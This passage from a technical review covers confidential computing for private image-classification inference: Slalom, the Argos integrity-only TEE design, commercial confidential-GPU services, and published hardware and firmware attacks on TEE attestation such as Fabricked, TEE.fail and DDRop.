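MobileNet gains least because its designers had already minimized the work in each layer. The ResNet figures for hidden images come from a preliminary version that did all the required operations but didn't construct the masks properly. Converting the weights and inputs to whole numbers lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

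Slalom exposes the weights to the host because the GPU needs them. It therefore suits a host that owns the model or runs a public one, but not the vendor in the example above.

### A TEE that has no secrets to lose

Slalom and the hospital example both rely on the TEE to keep the image secret, and TEEs have a poor record at this. Drean and colleagues cite a survey of 43 published attacks, most of which exploit side channels. In a side-channel attack, a program on the same processor learns secrets from effects such as which data is in a shared cache. Such attacks can't change what another program does.

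Drean and colleagues therefore designed Argos, a system in which the TEE guarantees only integrity. The image stays encrypted with FHE throughout, so an attacker who reads the TEE's memory sees only ciphertexts. The only secret on the server is the key that signs the attestation. Argos keeps it in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component that shares no cache with the main processor. Argos needs no special processor and can run on most machines made since 2008.

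A small monitor program isolates the FHE computation from the operating system and hashes the program, its inputs and its outputs. At the end, the TPM signs a record of these hashes. The client checks the signature and the record before it decrypts anything, so the host can't learn the key by sending malformed ciphertexts and seeing which ones the client reports as errors. With an ordinary TEE, the client has to verify the TEE before sending any data, but here one signature at the end is enough because the data stays encrypted on the server.

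Drean and colleagues timed Argos on the test computations of Viand and colleagues from the previous section:

| Method | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof (Groth16) | 473 s | 634 s |
| First-generation SGX, as measured by Viand and colleagues | 1.1 s | 1.26 s |
| Newer SGX | 0.0018 s | 0.0036 s |
| Argos | 0.0025 s | 0.0044 s |

These times come from different machines, so the fairest comparison is between each protected computation and the same computation run without protection on the same machine. By that measure, Argos added 3% to the running time on average, and newer SGX added 3% to 15%. The TPM's signature takes another 0.196 seconds, over 40 times as long as the largest test. The signature would add less than 0.1% to an encrypted ResNet-20 prediction that takes 301 seconds, and one signature can cover a whole batch.

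Drean and colleagues tested Argos on small circuits and two database applications, not CNNs. Argos protects programs only on the main processor, so a host would lose the GPU acceleration that cuts the running time of encrypted CNNs to half a second, unless someone extends the protection to GPUs. For a host with its own database, Drean and colleagues add a hash of the database to the signed record and check that the database's values are in a safe range. The same steps should work for a model's weights.

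Trusted hardware can also be combined with secret sharing. CrypTFlow protects a semi-honest protocol against malicious servers by running it inside SGX. According to Drean and colleagues, this makes the protocol take about three times as long.

If an attacker breaks Argos, for example by stealing the signing key, the host can pass off wrong answers as correct ones but still can't read the images directly. It could go back to learning the client's key from complaints, though, so an unnoticed break might eventually expose the images too.

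### Confidential GPUs in commercial services

Chip makers have since removed much of the need for Slalom. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. In June 2026, the Japanese companies Sakura Internet and Acompany ran AI predictions on NVIDIA H200 GPUs with Intel TDX while hiding the data from the data-centre operator, according to クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026).

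Several AI companies now offer such a service or are testing one:

- CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, offers attestation that customers can connect to their own key systems, so that a system releases a key only after it has received valid evidence. Protection for data in use across processors, GPUs and the links between them is still a plan. The company intends to start with selected servers, and expects the first of NVIDIA's new HGX Rubin machines in the last quarter of 2026.
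- Cohere has added confidential computing to its Model Vault service so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, it plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything.
- OpenAI began a closed test of its Private Inference service in November 2026 with a small group of companies. It has given no date for a wider launch, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

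Most of these services run language models. A CNN needs far less memory, so nothing obvious stops a vendor from running one in the same way.

Cohere's plan to publish its software matters as much as the hardware, because a measurement is useless to a client who can't find out what the measured program does. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says the provider should publish its source code and the resulting measurements, and public logs should keep the attestations so that an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

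Miller also reports a less encouraging case, in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a reseller of AI models, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. One in three looks bad for TEEs, because providers that use them handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But three providers is a tiny sample, and the case doesn't show that the hardware failed, because a prompt can also leak through a flaw in the provider's own software.

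### What attackers have broken

Attacks in 2025 and 2026 undermined attestation itself, some using only software. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed one called Fabricked in April 2026. The host tampers with the firmware that starts the server, so AMD's processor doesn't set up its memory protection properly. The host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, and the attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, and the company released updates.

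*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates another software attack, on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version to stop a host from running old, flawed firmware and claiming to be up to date. The researchers extracted the secret from which the processor derives those keys. With it, a host could presumably sign for the newest version while running a flawed one.

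Other attacks require placing a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the way server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory can tell when a value repeats. Fixing this requires new hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

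In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found that server memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest data or an older version. Their interposer, built from about $160 of parts, makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data.

On Intel TDX, an attacker could start a virtual machine with any program and give it the measurement of a trusted one. This would defeat every step of the hospital's check. The host could run a backdoored detector under the vendor's measurement, and the hospital would send it readable scans.

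| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software and firmware | Firmware updates |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the memory | Intel: out of scope |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Control of the software and a brief physical visit | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

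Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* repeats the company's position that it doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch can't fix the problem.

### The host owns the building

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the attacker is another customer of the same cloud. But vendors also sell TEEs as protection against the cloud provider, which owns the servers and employs the people who install them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and authorities that compel access as possible routes for a physical attack. An attacker has to install the interposer only once, which takes minutes, and can do the rest through software.

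*TEE Anchor* argues, by contrast, that machines in a cloud provider's guarded data centre are harder for attackers to reach. This is true of outsiders. It also helps if the organisation that runs a server vouches that the server is its own, as the paper proposes, because a key stolen from one machine may let an attacker imitate a genuine TEE elsewhere. This would probably also make the redirection attack on attested connections harder. But the client then has to trust the host's claim that the server is in its data centre.

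How much this matters depends on who the host is. A small provider that rents space in someone else's data centre has less to lose than a large cloud company, and less control over who can physically reach its machines.

Argos isn't immune to physical tampering either. Drean and colleagues exclude most physical attacks from their threat model, and Argos doesn't encrypt the server's memory. A host that can alter that memory while the program runs could probably change the computation and still get a valid signature, though the images in memory would remain encrypted under the client's key.
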